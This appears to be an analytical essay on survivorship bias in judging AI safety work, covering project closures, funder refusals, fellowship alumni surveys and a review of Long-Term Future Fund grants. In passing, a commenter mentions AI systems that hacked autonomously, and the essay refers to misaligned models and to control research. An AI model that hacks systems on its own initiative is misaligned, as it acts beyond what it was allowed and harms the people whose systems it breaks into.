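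Money is certainly short, but the reasons are uncertain. Funders could clarify some of them, but they seldom explain their decisions in public. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy did try to correct what he called a growing number of misconceptions about its grants, though he warned that he wouldn't have much time for comments.

### A startup and a support group

The AISafety.com startup had less reason to argue with its funder. *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* (Elverlin, 2023) describes a plan to automate office work for companies with GPT-3, an early large language model, in return for data useful to alignment research. Elverlin put in about $55,000 and took no salary, and the Long-Term Future Fund added $50,000. The company sold one preliminary project for $1,300 a month, which pleased the client but didn't provide the research data.

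After 18 months Elverlin gave three reasons for stopping. The client was not going to buy the full project, Microsoft looked likely to offer something similar, and the research had lost its point. GPT-3 followed standard procedure even when a person would see a reason to depart from it, and Elverlin had thought this might reveal a general weakness of language models in strategic reasoning. Experiments with GPT-4 suggested that GPT-3 just wasn't very capable.

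The spending and the decision to stop are documented, and some of the code is public. The reasons are Elverlin's own interpretation. He inferred from a month of stalling that the client preferred an internal project, and nobody else can ask the client, who is anonymous. Competition from Microsoft was a forecast. A commenter suggested that the team could have tested demand by first doing the work by hand, and Elverlin agreed that they might then have failed faster.

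The fund's view of the result isn't public, but Elverlin had estimated a 60% chance of failure in his application. In November 2021 he had privately put the chance of success at only 20%. Calling the grant a mistake because the startup failed would be outcome bias.

A researcher who checked today whether AISafety.com had survived would find a working website and could easily miss this failure. Elverlin expected the organization to pivot, and AISafety.com is now the resource site that hosts the map of the field. Elverlin is the project lead, and the site receives about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

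In its closing notice, AI Safety Support described the closure as an "indefinite pause" and gave lack of funding as one factor among others. Readers asked what the other factors were. One commenter believed the cause was "100%" lack of funding, which contradicted the notice. The organization's head then confirmed that burnout and lack of funds were both factors, and added that even a full grant wouldn't have helped, because they no longer wanted to be in charge when the next round of fundraising came.

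The head also said that AI Safety Support ran out of money while it waited for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. A private donor who could have funded it for a year hesitated, assuming that the fund had plenty of money and must therefore have concerns. A few days after announcing the pause, the head learned that the fund was itself short of money and would already have rejected the application if it had been below the usual bar. By this account, the donor mistook the delay for a sign of concerns. No one from the fund replied in that discussion, so this is only one side's version.

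### What a closure shows about impact

A project's closure doesn't by itself show that it achieved little, though people sometimes infer this. The inference holds only if the project ended because funders or leaders stopped backing it, they did so because they thought it ineffective, and they were right. Their judgement about what the project would achieve next must also be true of what it had already done.

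Many projects end for reasons that have little to do with their value. A campaign formed to pass one law has no reason to continue once the law passes. A founder may leave or get too tired to go on. A project can also end for several reasons at once. In *RAISE post-mortem*, the founder of an AI safety education project gave three reasons for quitting: having no money left, being tired, and having come to think the project less important. Only the last has much to do with the project's value.

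The second premise fails for AI Safety Support, if its head's account is right, because the money ran out before the fund had reached a decision. It holds better for CAIP, because Open Philanthropy judged the lobbying record too weak. Longview's refusal falls in between, because a funder can turn down work worth doing in order to fund work it thinks is better.

Outsiders can't easily test whether funders judge correctly. Funders often have private information about a group, but in policy work they may wait years to find out whether a decision was right.

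A decision to close an organization is about whether to spend another year's money on it. An organization could do its most useful work in its first two years, train people who go elsewhere, and then have little left to offer. Closing it would then be sensible even though its record was good.

A project's closure is still some evidence that it was ineffective, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often ineffective projects close than effective ones. Suppose 20% of projects are effective, and that within five years 30% of the effective ones and 45% of the others close. Then learning that a project closed lowers the estimated chance that it was effective only from 20% to about 14%. If just 15% of the effective projects closed, that chance would fall to about 8%.

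The gap between those closure rates may be small. One commenter on *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations* lives in Gulu, in northern Uganda, where hundreds of charities operate, and couldn't recall any closing in ten years because their leaders thought they weren't doing enough good. Charity Entrepreneurship, now called AIM, is an incubator that starts charities mainly outside AI safety. By its own rough figures, two in five match or beat the strongest charities in their fields, two in five stay small or have unclear cost-effectiveness, and one in five closes within two years without much impact. So even at an incubator that favours closing weak projects, only about a third of the charities that weren't clear successes had closed.

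### When funders get the blame

Not every closure is a funder's error. Almost any organization that closes could have continued for a while with more money, so "lack of funding" explains few closures. It helps to ask whether another year's grant would have kept the project going. It clearly would have for CAIP. It would not have for AI Safety Support by the time of the announcement, though an earlier decision might have changed that. Elverlin's startup would still have lacked a customer and a research question. Even when a grant would have kept a project going, the funder may have been right to spend the money on something else.

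Other accounts attribute the failure mostly to the project itself. The organizer of a five-week research programme wrote in *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* that it attracted 298 applicants and then went wrong, largely through fixable mistakes. Coordinal's founder criticized the funding system, and Coefficient Giving had turned down a $1 million budget because of too little research experience. But the founder also admitted to trying to do three jobs at once and showing the product to hardly anyone.

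Refusals from many funders are weaker evidence against a project when the funders follow one another's decisions. Eight institutions and individual donors refused to fund CAIP. Suppose each would wrongly turn down a worthwhile group half the time. If they decided independently, all eight would turn down such a group only about 0.4% of the time. If seven of them followed the eighth, all eight would turn it down half the time.

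Funders in this field seem to follow each other to some extent. AI Safety Support's donor waited for the Long-Term Future Fund. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders told CAIP that they had mainly deferred to people in Washington, and some of the funders who turned CAIP down cited what they had heard from third parties. When Green-Lowe appealed to the public, a commenter who knew little about CAIP treated the earlier refusals as a reason for caution. That was reasonable for someone with no other information, but another refusal on those grounds would have added almost no new evidence about CAIP.

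Published accounts can't show how often funders are at fault when projects fail. Former grantees have a reason to play down a funder's mistakes, and funders have a reason to keep their criticisms of grantees private. As a result, mistakes by both groups are underreported, and it's unclear which group's are underreported more.

### Has praise for quitting gone too far?

*Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations* discusses the warm reception of some closures. Its anonymous author worried that founders were learning to treat early setbacks as a reason to stop. A project with a 20% chance of success can be worth pursuing if success would be valuable enough, and it will usually look like a failure in its early years. Policy work seemed especially at risk because it depends on relationships that take a long time to build.

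Someone from AIM disagreed, arguing that founders still keep weak projects going too long. They would expect more impact if, out of six new charities, the bottom two closed after two years and their staff and money went to the top two. That would mean closing about a third, roughly double AIM's actual rate. The post's author agreed about moving the money but doubted the benefit of moving the staff, because the jobs these founders move into attract strong candidates anyway. A funder could therefore be right to withdraw from a project even if its founder is right to continue it.

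AIM's position seems stronger for most charities, because they rarely close over poor results. The case is less clear for AI safety policy, where two years may be too short to identify the bottom third.

One commenter noted that founders who announce a voluntary shutdown get a warm response, which a complaint about a funder probably wouldn't get. This praise encourages more accounts of failure, but mostly from people who chose to stop. People who ran out of money while still believing in their project have less to gain from writing about it.

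Another commenter defended persistence with examples of companies that nearly failed, including Apple, which was near bankruptcy in the 1990s, and Nvidia, which laid off half its staff in 1997. The commenter mentioned that Nvidia competed with about a hundred other startups, but did not say how many of them had been as persistent.

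## Explaining success by looking only at successes

People read postmortems and impact narratives partly to decide what to fund next. They often reason that because certain past efforts in AI safety mattered and shared a trait, such as a founder who ignored the experts, funders should look for new work with that trait.

Even if everyone agrees on which efforts mattered, a trait they share is no guide to funding until someone checks how common it is among failures. Suppose 20 of 100 projects succeeded, and 16 of those 20 had founders who ignored expert opinion. What that means depends on how many of the 80 failed projects had founders like that:

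| Failures with the trait | Success rate with the trait | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of 80 | 33% (16 of 48) | 8% (4 of 52) |
| 64 of 80 | 20% (16 of 80) | 20% (4 of 20) |
| 76 of 80 | 17% (16 of 92) | 50% (4 of 8) |

The same 20 successes appear in every row, whether ignoring experts quadruples a project's chances of success or cuts them by about two-thirds. An interviewer could talk to all 20 successful founders at length without finding out which is true.

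### The steady method and the risky one

Looking only at survivors can make the worse of two methods look better. In a hypothetical case, 100 groups use a steady method, and each produces work worth 5 units. Another 100 use a risky method, and 20 of them produce work worth 20 units each, while the other 80 produce nothing and close. The surviving risky groups average 20 units, but all 100 risky groups average 4, which is less than the steady groups' 5.

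The steady groups average 5 and the risky ones 4, so the steady method is better. But an observer ten years later finds 100 steady groups worth 5 each and 20 risky groups worth 20 each, so the risky method looks four times as good. If the observer writes a book about the 20 most valuable groups, every group in it will have used the risky method.

Finding a few of the closed groups doesn't fix this. If the observer finds 20 of the 80, the risky method averages 10 and still looks twice as good as the steady one. The methods look equal only when the observer has found 60.

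There is a shortcut, though. If the closed groups produced nothing, then

$$\text{average of all groups} = \text{average of survivors} \times \text{share that survived}.$$

For the risky method this gives 20 × 0.2 = 4. The smaller the share of groups that survive a method, the more looking only at survivors overstates its value. With this shortcut, a researcher can correct the comparison using a decent estimate of how many groups closed, even without knowing anything about them individually.

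This conclusion assumes that closed groups produced nothing, but closure is only weak evidence of that. If each closed group had done work worth 2 before its money ran out, the risky method would average 5.6 and would be the better choice after all.

Observers trying to learn from other organizations mostly see the survivors, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of those. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell (2003) showed that risky practices can seem to improve performance in such a sample even if they have no relation to performance among all organizations. Unreliable and poorly informed practices will look better than reliable, informed ones, and concentrating resources will look better than spreading them.

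Comparing only the research groups that survive can make concentrating on one agenda look better than it is. In a simple example, a group has five people, and each research agenda has an independent 20% chance of working out. The group could put everyone on one agenda, which would be worth 25 if it worked, or give each person a separate agenda worth 5. The expected value is 5 either way, but a group with one agenda ends up with nothing 80% of the time, compared with 33% for a group with five. If groups with nothing to show close down, the surviving single-agenda groups average 25 and the surviving five-agenda groups average about 7.4.

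Accounts that include failures can still mislead if they describe failures and successes in different words. Denrell told Stanford GSB (2004), the university's business school, that people tend to see "visionary management" in a decision that turned out well and "reckless behavior" in one that didn't. A researcher who used later accounts to sort AI safety founders into visionary and reckless would find that nearly all the visionaries had succeeded. It would be safer to record what the founders did, such as hiring ten people with six months' money in the bank. Denrell also conceded that allowing for missing failures doesn't reveal what causes success, because so many variables and so much luck are involved.

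### Being right about AI

In 2015 a journalist went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and wrote an article worrying about how many people there wanted to talk about AI risk. In a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the same writer, who now works at Coefficient Giving, called that article an obvious mistake.

The essay's main examples are three people the writer met at the conference. Chris Olah more or less founded modern interpretability and later co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell is responsible for the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. All three bet their careers on AI becoming enormously important, and the writer now trusts the community they came from "much, much more".

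The writer also admits not remembering everyone from that conference. People who later became prominent are easier to remember, so these three were selected partly by their success. To judge the bet, a researcher would need the list of attendees and would have to look up those who made the same bet and failed. The forum user who quit a job in 2017 and got no offers from safety organizations made much the same bet, though they may not have been at the conference.

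The essay's evidence about prediction is stronger. The community correctly expected AI to matter enormously when few experts did. The writer also cites two forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for 2025, made at the end of 2024, were very accurate, except that they underestimated how much money AI companies would make. Recording a forecast in advance prevents anyone from selecting it because it came true, although a writer can still choose which forecasters to mention.

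A fair test would take many small groups whose predictions mainstream experts dismissed, and count how often each was right. The writer mentions one group that made some bad predictions, the Extropians, whose mailing list discussed how technology might transform humanity. Many members of the early AI safety community came from that group. So some of the failed forecasts and some of the successful ones came from overlapping groups, which makes it harder to say what the successful forecasters had that the others lacked.

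Commenters on the essay stressed that being right about AI is different from changing what happened. One, a self-described outsider, accepted that the community had been right about AI progress but saw little evidence that it had altered AI's course. Companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable and to understand them. Films had spread the idea of dangerous superintelligence decades earlier. In Australia, the advocacy group Good Ancestors had probably contributed to the government's interest in an AI safety institute, but official statements emphasized deepfakes and jobs, so the commenter thought the government might have become interested anyway.

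Several replies answered a different question. One person pointed out that interpretability tools can detect misaligned goals in tests, and someone else explained that the doubt was about whether the safety community had made interpretability start earlier or grow faster. Another person listed government safety institutes, independent evaluators and training programmes. A reader objected that these are intermediate steps and that the list didn't address what would have happened without them. The person who made the list largely accepted this, but suspected that Redwood's work on control (keeping AI systems safe to use even if they are misaligned) depended on Redwood. They also thought that getting something earlier is valuable even if it would have come eventually.

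That last point seems right, and it changes how much credit is due. If Olah's work brought interpretability forward by two years, it deserves credit for those two years of earlier progress, not for everything the field has since produced. Even a complete denominator would not be enough to estimate the two years. It can show how often good outcomes followed a certain kind of effort, but someone still has to estimate how many would have happened without it.

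### Following up alumni

Training programmes can study their own results more easily than most AI safety projects because they know whom they trained. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024 and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment research, including 29% who were doing it independently.

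The survey found about 56 alumni in alignment work and left about 85 unaccounted for. Depending on what those 85 were doing, the share of all alumni in alignment work could be anywhere from 36% to 90%. It is probably below the 78% found among respondents, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, but the size of the gap can't be estimated from the replies.

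A correction that MATS made to the survey offers a small hint about the alumni who never replied. MATS knew of three alumni from these programmes who were working on AI capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful. Two of them replied in September 2024, too late for the statistics, which put capabilities work at 1.4%, or one person in 72. Adding the two would give 4.1%. MATS rightly argued that adding only these two would be misleading, because several other alumni had also replied late. But people who reply late may be more like those who never reply than prompt repliers are, so it would have been useful to see all the late answers together.

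The survey also has no comparison group. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). People who get through this process tend to be capable researchers who already want to work on AI safety, and many would presumably have entered the field without it. The natural comparison is with applicants who narrowly missed an offer. If 60% of them were working in the field three years later, an 80% rate among alumni would mean that MATS had raised the rate by about 20 percentage points.

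When MATS asked alumni what difference the programme had made, 78% said that their published research "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. This figure combines two very different answers. It also covers only alumni who chose to reply, who may have liked the programme more than those who didn't, although one called the experience slightly negative overall. In its analysis of a later survey with 123 replies, MATS warns that the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and suggests reading the results as an upper bound on its impact.

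Recruiting notices have less room for such warnings. MATS wrote in the advertisement for its ninth programme that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In its notice for summer 2026, it gave about 80% for alumni in general. The figure may rest on more than surveys, since MATS was also tracing alumni through public information.

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also reports 80%, based on the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. This is weaker confirmation than it may appear, because Clay could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has gone back to ordinary software work might well leave it out. Commenters found the figure surprisingly high and asked how Clay had defined working in AI safety. Clay replied that there was no formal definition and that the judgements were made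 somewhat by eye.

The organizers of a 2022 online course on AI alignment avoided some of these problems by looking up everyone they had accepted. Of 342 people, 18 were already working on AI safety when the course began. By 2024, using online profiles and a survey, the organizers could find 123 who were. Since they searched for signs of safety work, they presumably counted anyone without such signs as not doing any, so missing information would have made the course look worse.

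The organizers also considered how much credit the course deserved. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety, and the organizers believed the course had only helped them get there sooner or do better work. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied, and the organizers thought most of them would not be in the field without the course. The course's success rate is therefore 36% if everyone now in the field counts, 31% if those who were already there are excluded, and at most 6% if only the 20 count. Some of those 20 might have become interested anyway, because AI became much more prominent between 2022 and 2024.

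### Histories that start from the harms

Selection can also make a good approach look bad. If 30 of the risky groups in the earlier example had succeeded instead of 20, the risky method would average 6, beating the steady method's 5. But a researcher who studied only the groups that closed would find 70 groups, all of which had used the risky method, and would probably advise against it.

Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* is a history of this type, though a careful one. Ngo, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that the field planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities and mostly did the reverse. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed learning from human feedback. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, led the effort to scale up GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models. Several people who cared about alignment joined WebGPT,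 a project that let a model browse the web, on the theory that looking things up would make it more honest. OpenAI built ChatGPT largely from that project, and its launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

Ngo then asks what the people involved had in common. One answer is a habit of treating a bad outcome as so inevitable that contributing to it hardly matters. Another is the "overhang" argument, which is that speeding up AI now uses up the easy improvements, so later progress will be slower and less dangerous. Ngo is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power, but doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

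This is the argument from shared traits again, with harms in place of successes. Testing it again requires knowing how many people reasoned this way without doing harm, and how much harm came from people who reasoned differently. Commenters on Ngo's series supplied some cases. One pointed out that MIRI, which Ngo cites as an example of clear thinking, had for years planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully, because the first step was to solve theoretical problems and MIRI never got past it. Ngo also blames the habit of judging actions by their expected consequences. Another commenter replied that many rival moral philosophies of the early nineteenth century had supported policies that people now consider evil.

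A couple of counterexamples show how much work it would take to establish that a style of reasoning caused the damage. They don't refute Ngo, since critics choose their cases too.

Blame, like credit, depends on what would have happened otherwise. Paul Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations, without human feedback on its outputs. Ngo disagrees, citing OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. Even if human feedback was essential to ChatGPT, another company might have developed the method a year or two later.

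Ngo complains that people can always defend the overhang argument, because "we can always construct counterfactuals which are worse than our current situation". The complaint is fair, but critics can just as easily construct counterfactuals that are better. One commenter asked what the balance between alignment and capabilities would have been if nobody had tried to do alignment research in public. Another suspected that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, in which case it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake.

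Ngo's preferred alternative also has an uncertain record. Ngo thinks MIRI had been so far ahead on AI risk that Open Philanthropy should have given it much more funding in 2016 and 2017. MIRI's main programme then was agent foundations, which it gave up in 2024. With more money, MIRI might have found a solution, or it might have done more of the same work without finding one.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, suggests that the field may have been too weak to do what Ngo wanted. It lists six struggles over the direction of OpenAI, from Elon Musk's departure to the campaign that stopped the company from becoming fully for-profit, and counts two wins for the safety side. Because the list includes both wins and losses, it is more useful than a history of either alone, though it covers only struggles that became public. The reply also describes a hypothetical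 company where winning such a struggle requires the support of half the staff and safety advocates have 5%. They would lose however well they reasoned, so a historian who blamed the loss on a flaw in their thinking would be wrong.

*Have we already lost?* (2026) handles selection better in one respect, because it starts from a plan. The plan, as the author understood it in 2024, was to buy time through voluntary commitments by AI companies, get useful safety research out of fairly capable AI systems, and turn that research into technical and policy solutions. By early 2026, much of this had gone badly. Companies had weakened their commitments or never made strong ones, ambitious research programmes hadn't produced major results, and the US administration opposed the whole idea of AI safety. The author also thought that so many safety researchers had gone to Anthropic that the field barely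 existed outside it.

The author still answered no to the question in the title. Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, so plans that relied on a safety-minded company leading the field had become more plausible. Improvised alignment methods had kept working in more capable systems than some people expected. Most of the government safety institutes and company safety teams of 2024 still existed. The last point treats survival as success, but an institute can survive a change of government without keeping its influence.

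Working through a plan makes it harder to report only the good or only the bad results. But the author reconstructed this plan in 2026 and may have best remembered the parts that later events made important. One commenter said it was the plan of one circle of organizations, and that others had worked on making different plans possible. Others disputed particular verdicts. One called the remark about Anthropic an exaggeration because many other safety organizations exist, and another thought it was plausible for technical research but false for policy. A third doubted the author's assumption that no major actor would knowingly release a misaligned superintelligence, and named Musk and his company xAI as a possible exception.

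People also disagree about whether alignment methods have gone well. A commenter on Ngo's series wrote that technical safety had become surprisingly good. Ngo found this bizarre, given recent incidents in which AI systems had hacked autonomously. The commenter agreed that the incidents were a serious problem, but had been thinking of research that developers couldn't yet apply. Anyone counting successes would first have to decide whether they meant the behavior of current AI systems or progress in such research.

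### Worlds without a catastrophe

One kind of survivorship bias would remain even if researchers had a perfect record of every project. Nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone, so all histories of safety work come from worlds where that hasn't happened. A blogger makes this argument with a long list of nuclear close calls and laboratory accidents, and concludes that people can learn almost nothing about the probability of extinction from having survived, because history would look the same to them whether humanity had been fairly lucky or absurdly lucky.

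If that argument is correct, the fact that AI hasn't killed everyone is no evidence that safety work helped. Even if the argument is wrong, that fact is very weak evidence. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe up to now was 1% if safety work helped and 2% if it didn't. Someone who began with a 50% credence that the work had helped would raise it to 50.3% after taking survival into account in the ordinary way. If they accepted the argument, they would go back to 50%.

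The argument matters more if the danger was great. With chances of 10% and 50% instead of 1% and 2%, ordinary reasoning would raise the probability that safety work helped from 50% to 64%, and the argument would cancel the whole increase. So only people who believe that humanity has already narrowly escaped an AI disaster would have to give safety work much less credit. One commenter on the 2026 essay about being right thought instead that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one yet.

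The argument also gets much weaker if a catastrophe would leave survivors. A reader of the blog post objected that none of the nuclear incidents could have killed more than about a quarter of the world's population. The post's author replied that even a partial catastrophe leaves fewer people to look back on it. That is true, but the effect is modest. If an event that would kill a quarter of humanity had a 50% chance of happening, about 43% of the people who could be alive afterwards, rather than 50%, would be in worlds where it had happened, so people looking back would underestimate the risk slightly. An AI accident that kills nobody would not create this bias.

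People can therefore check most of what safety work tries to achieve in the short term, such as whether a company adopted a test or whether a certain type of accident became rarer. It is hard to infer from these results how much the risk of extinction has changed. Kidd, a co-director of MATS, writes that nobody can directly observe reductions in that risk in the near term, and that the measures people use instead could be highly misleading. Kidd still thinks people should try, and would like AI safety to have an equivalent of GiveWell, an organization that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar.

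Sceptics can't use the absence of a catastrophe as evidence against safety work either. We would see no catastrophe whether the danger was never real or safety work removed it. Telling these apart takes evidence about particular safeguards, such as a test that compares a model's behaviour with the safeguard on and off.

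## A complete grant round as denominator: the Long-Term Future Fund in 2018 and 2019

People compile directories and surveys of AI safety after projects have had time to disappear, but a funder's list of grants includes the failures from the start. Someone working from a directory can't tell how many projects it lacks, and so can't say how far off a success rate based on it might be. A researcher working from a grant list may still be unable to find out what happened to some of the grants, but this is a smaller problem because they can count these missing outcomes and calculate how much they could change the answer.

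Grant lists can also record what the funder expected. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the fund's managers explained their recommendations, some at length. One manager, Oliver Habryka, wrote that of the grants he had recommended, he was probably least confident about $10,000 for a period of self-study. Anyone trying to reconstruct that doubt two years later, knowing how the grant turned out, would be prone to hindsight bias.

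A grant list leaves out projects that were not funded. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), the official notice of an earlier round, reports that the fund received more than 50 applications from smaller projects and supported three. A success rate based on the list therefore describes only projects that one funder chose, which are presumably better than the average idea.

### The review

In 2021, Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up the recipients from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. The review skipped the fund's first two rounds, which went mostly to established organizations and came with little explanation. It sorted 23 grants into five categories:

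| Category | Grants | Share of grants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | 13% | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. The review doesn't name them. Ozzie Gooen, who suggested the project, had received two grants in these rounds, worth $90,000 together, so some caution was warranted. The five were excluded because of the reviewer's connections rather than their results, so leaving them out is less worrying than omitting a failure. It could still bias the results if people with more connections in the field also tend to do better.

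The 23 grants and the five exclusions make 28. That matches the fund's records only if two grants that it never paid also count. The fund made five grants in November 2018, and EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 that it paid and two, worth $48,000, that the managers recommended but private donors ended up paying for. Including these two makes sense, because the managers chose them in the same way as the others and the projects got their money. (The review's dollar total is $20,000 lower than the fund's, for no obvious reason.)

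Going by the descriptions, about 16 of the 28 are directly about AI. The rest include a summit on biological risks, research on the psychology of effective altruism and several forecasting projects. So a success rate for these rounds would not quite be a success rate for AI safety.

Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related discussion site, aiming to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. Consulting more people would have taken much more effort, although Sempere did follow up on some of the grants. A private version of the review evaluates the grants one by one, and the public version includes two of these evaluations as examples.

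The first is of Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. At the time of the grant his videos averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, though the figures given work out closer to 8. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters and probably some advertising income, so the fund couldn't take credit for every view, but even 30 cents a view seemed cheap. Sempere rated the grant as more successful than expected.

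According to the review, the videos' value depended on whether they produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, not on views, and this was hard to measure. In a later discussion of the fund, one person said they knew people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos. That is the right kind of evidence, but it doesn't show how many people did so or what they would have done otherwise.

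The second example is Vyacheslav Matyuhin's $50,000 for Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Matyuhin told Sempere that the grant had kept Kocherga running until 2020, when it became financially independent. It had since moved online and was running 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere judged the grant as successful as expected, because the case for Kocherga's impact looked much as it had three years earlier.

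This rating depends mostly on the grantee's own report, and partly on treating survival as success. An outcome can also easily go missing for reasons unrelated to the project itself. Kocherga's website was in Russian, which the reviewer didn't read, so if Matyuhin hadn't answered, the grant might well have ended up under "very little information".

### What share succeeded?

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, if the six with very little information are counted as failures. Dropping those six raises the rate to 11 of 17 (65%), which assumes that they succeeded as often as the others.

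The method of bounds makes neither assumption. It counts all the missing outcomes first as failures and then as successes, which gives the lowest and highest values that the rate could take. With $n$ grants, $h$ known successes and $m$ missing outcomes,

$$\frac{h}{n} \;\le\; \text{true rate} \;\le\; \frac{h+m}{n}.$$

For the 23 grants, the rate is between 48% and 74%. The five excluded grants are missing outcomes too, for anyone who wants a rate for the whole of both rounds, and adding them widens the range to 39% to 79%. The same calculation works for money:

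| What is counted | Known successes | Missing outcomes | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 grants | 11 | 6 | 48% | 74% |
| All 28 grants | 11 | 11 | 39% | 79% |
| Money in the 23 grants | $325,750 | $287,900 | 41% | 76% |
| Money in all 28 grants | $325,750 | $482,900 | 33% | 81% |

The width of the range is $m/n$, the share of outcomes that are missing. A review of 230 grants with 60 missing would have a range of the same width. But tracing three of the six missing grants here would have halved it.

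Successes make up 48% of the grants but only 41% of the money because the grants with no known outcome were larger, averaging $48,000 compared with about $30,000 for the rest. Among the 17 grants with a known outcome, successes make up 65% of the grants and 63% of the money, so the larger grants in that group did about as well as the smaller ones.

The largest grant in either round may explain this. It gave $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. That is too much to fit into any of the four categories with a verdict. (The top category totals $178,500, but $39,000 of that is Miles's, which leaves $139,500.) So CFAR must have been either one of the six with little information or one of the five exclusions. If it was one of the six, leaving it out gives 50% by both number and money.

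### What does silence mean?

The bounds are wide because every missing grant could have failed, or every one could have succeeded. To narrow them, a reviewer has to decide how to interpret a search that finds nothing.

Sempere at first took a lack of visible output as a sign of failure, then followed up on some of the grants. Some of these grantees had produced work, but it was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand. Counting every grant without visible output as a failure would therefore have made the fund look worse than it was.

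Finding no information about a grant can still be evidence about whether it succeeded. In a discussion with readers, the reviewer suggested starting with the probabilities that a project is visibly good, silently good, visibly bad or silently bad. Suppose these are 40%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Before any search, a project has a 50% chance of being good. If the search finds nothing, only the two silent possibilities remain, and the chance drops to 10 in 40, or 25%. Applying that to the six missing grants adds 1.5 expected successes to the 11 known ones, for a success rate of 54%. The four probabilities are invented, and different ones could put the rate anywhere within the bounds.

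One reader accepted this reasoning for a whole round of grants but not for a public verdict on a single person. Someone who got a grant to write a book and never produced one may have failed, or may have had cancer. The reader thought a published evaluation should say only that it was unclear what had happened. That seems right, and it doesn't affect the calculation, since the rate for a round depends on how many of the grants with no visible result failed, not which ones.

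### The "30 to 40%" figure

Sempere summed up the result as "a 30 to 40% success rate", but the review doesn't explain where that figure came from. Of the 23 grants, 26% beat expectations, and 48% met or beat them. Counting all the missing and excluded grants as failures gives 39% by number and 33% by money, which fits the range but may be a coincidence. The figure could also be a rough impression, or reflect a stricter idea of success than meeting expectations. At least 48% of the 23 grants worked out as planned, so quoting 30 to 40% as that share understates it.

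The bounds are also valid only if every verdict in the table is correct. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Sempere estimated that his grant review had contained two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones, "out of 24 grants" (the table has 23). If both significant mistakes were failures counted as successes, correcting them would lower the minimum success rate for the 23 grants from 48% to 39%. If both were successes counted as failures, correcting them would raise the maximum from 74% to 83%. Two errors can therefore have a fairly large effect, and in such a small sample, luck could also change the rate.

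Few reviewers publish an estimate of their own error rate, and this rate doesn't look bad for a method that relied on quick searches. By the same author's count, an earlier evaluation of ten prize-winning forum posts contained significant errors about at least three of them.

### Success compared with what?

The categories describe success relative to expectations. When a reader asked whose expectations, Sempere replied that he had looked at whether a grant achieved the purpose given in the fund's rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. The review judged each grant against its own aims because grants in such different fields had no common unit of measurement.

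The success rate therefore depends on how ambitious the purposes were. For example, two imaginary funders each make ten grants. The first funds ten small workshops, expects 1 unit of value from each, and gets it. The second funds ten research projects and expects 5 units from each, but nine produce nothing and the tenth produces 60. The first funder has a success rate of 100% and a total of 10 units, while the second has a success rate of 10% and a total of 60.

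The second funder's one good grant is a hit, meaning that its value is many times that of a typical grant. The review's top category groups hits with projects that did slightly better than planned. One reader pointed out that 99% of the impact could have come from a single grant, possibly even one that was "not as successful as hoped for". The reviewer agreed that not considering total value was among the post's weaker points.

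It isn't clear whether the fund should have been pleased with these results. Sempere found them intuitively disappointing but thought they might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader had the opposite first reaction, that so many positive results meant the fund wasn't taking enough risk. Another reader set aside the six missing grants and found that the remaining 17 split almost evenly, with six above expectations, five in line with them and six below. This reader thought the split mainly suggested that the fund was good at predicting how its grants would go. The table alone doesn't clearly favor any of these readings, but the last requires the least inference because the categories record how grants turned out relative to expectations.

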